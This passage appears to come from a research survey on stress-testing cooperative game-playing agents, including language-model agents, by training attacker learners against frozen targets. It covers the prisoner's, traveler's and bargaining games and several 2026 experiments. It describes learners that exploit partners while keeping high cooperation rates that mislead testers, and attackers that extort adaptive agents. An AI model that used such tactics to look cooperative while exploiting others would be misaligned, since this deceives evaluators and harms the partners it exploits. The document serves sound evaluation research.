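A successful attack can look like a failed one. Suppose a learner faces CCC with a threshold of 2.85 in a very long game. Under CCC's rule, the learner averages a payoff of about 2.6 if it defects at random in a fifth of rounds, about 2.95 if it defects in a tenth, about 3.1 if it defects in just under a twentieth, and 3 if it never defects. A learner that follows its reward would therefore defect less and less, settling at just under 5% of rounds. A tester who looked only at its cooperation rate of about 95% would conclude that CCC had taught it to cooperate. The tester should instead compare the learner's payoff with that of a partner that always cooperates.

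Training a selfish partner also tests only whether cheating earns the partner more than cooperating. In a social dilemma, the behavior that hurts the agent most may be quite different from the behavior that earns the partner most. For example, amTFT with two-round punishments loses a point every three rounds to a partner that always defects. A selfish learner would discover that cooperation earns more and stop defecting, so the test would never reveal how large that loss can become. To test whether an agent's shortfall is bounded, the attacker has to train on the negative of the agent's reward.

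### A harder test than a fixed defector

The usual reply to these objections is that a trained attacker is still a harder test than constant defection, the only attack that Safety and IncentC cover. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that retraining tests whether a learner can find any way to cheat, instead of whether one particular defector succeeds. Tit-for-two-tats supports their argument, since its IncentC is strongly positive, yet even a learner without memory discovers that cheating brings a higher reward.

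Testing an agent against a larger set of fixed opponents can still miss ways to exploit it. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) trains language models to resist a pool of hostile strategies and measures how much those strategies gain. The paper states that this is not true worst-case exploitability. A pool of only constant defectors would not reveal that tit-for-two-tats can be exploited, and an agent trained against a known pool can learn to resist only the strategies in it.

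The reply holds only if the learner does at least as well as the fixed strategies, and a poorly trained learner may not. In chess, the target withstood a trained attacker but lost to an existing program. Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack and use the attacker's best result. They can also test the attacker on an agent with a known weakness, as Timbers and colleagues did in poker. Tit-for-two-tats would work well for this in the prisoner's dilemma, since an attacker that can't get an average payoff close to 4 against it is too weak to be used as evidence that other agents are safe.

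A failed attack is more informative about ordinary learners. If the partners an agent will meet train with methods and budgets similar to the attacker's, the attacker's failure is direct evidence that they will fail to exploit the agent too. Timbers and colleagues also suggest measuring how much training an exploit requires, because an agent with one obscure weakness is better than one that anybody can beat. In Go, the attacker could still exploit a target that had more time to search, but it needed much longer to find the exploit.

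### Attacks published in 2026

Recent experiments have produced both failures and successes. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, the PPO learner that came to cooperate with a frozen RQA agent in the prisoner's dilemma can have defected while the agent cooperated in at most about one round in 200. One-sided defection lowers the players' combined reward by 2, and their average combined reward was only 0.01 below the maximum.

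The result for the traveler's dilemma is less conclusive. If one player names 10 and the other names 9, they get 7 and 11, a total of 18 instead of the 20 they would get if both named 10. The reported total of 19.3 would fit a learner that undercut its partner like this in about a third of rounds. The paper counts any number above 8 as cooperation, so it would not classify naming 9 as defection.

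Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report a successful attack in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their target had played against many random strategies and learned to work out its partner's strategy during a 100-round game and respond in the most profitable way. They froze the target's network, but it still adapted to its partner within each game. A new learner trained against it learned to extort it, using this adaptation to push it into unfair cooperation.

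Mutual cooperation in this game earns each player 1 point per round. The attacker earned about 0.9 per round with one training algorithm and about 1.25 with another. Each attacker faced a target trained with the same algorithm, so the difference could come from a weaker target or a better attacker, as Weis and colleagues point out. Training each attacker against both targets would separate the two explanations.

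Attacks also succeed in purely competitive games. In a fighting game described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO attackers won 90% to 96% of matches against frozen policies produced by each of three methods.

Among recent tests of this kind, the bargaining experiment by Liu and colleagues used the strongest models. Bargaining over a price is not a social dilemma, but the results show how far an attack can carry over to a new target. They trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer only against a seller of the same size, then tested it against a new seller, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. The buyer's average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 played both roles.

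An attacker may therefore not need access to the agent it is meant to exploit. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) also used a substitute, in the game Diplomacy. Its agent took too much computation to attack directly, so the researchers trained the attacker against an imitation that took less. They expected the imitation to be easier to exploit than the original. If it is, a failed attack on the imitation is fairly good evidence that the original is hard to exploit, but a successful attack would have to be repeated on the original to show that it is exploitable too.
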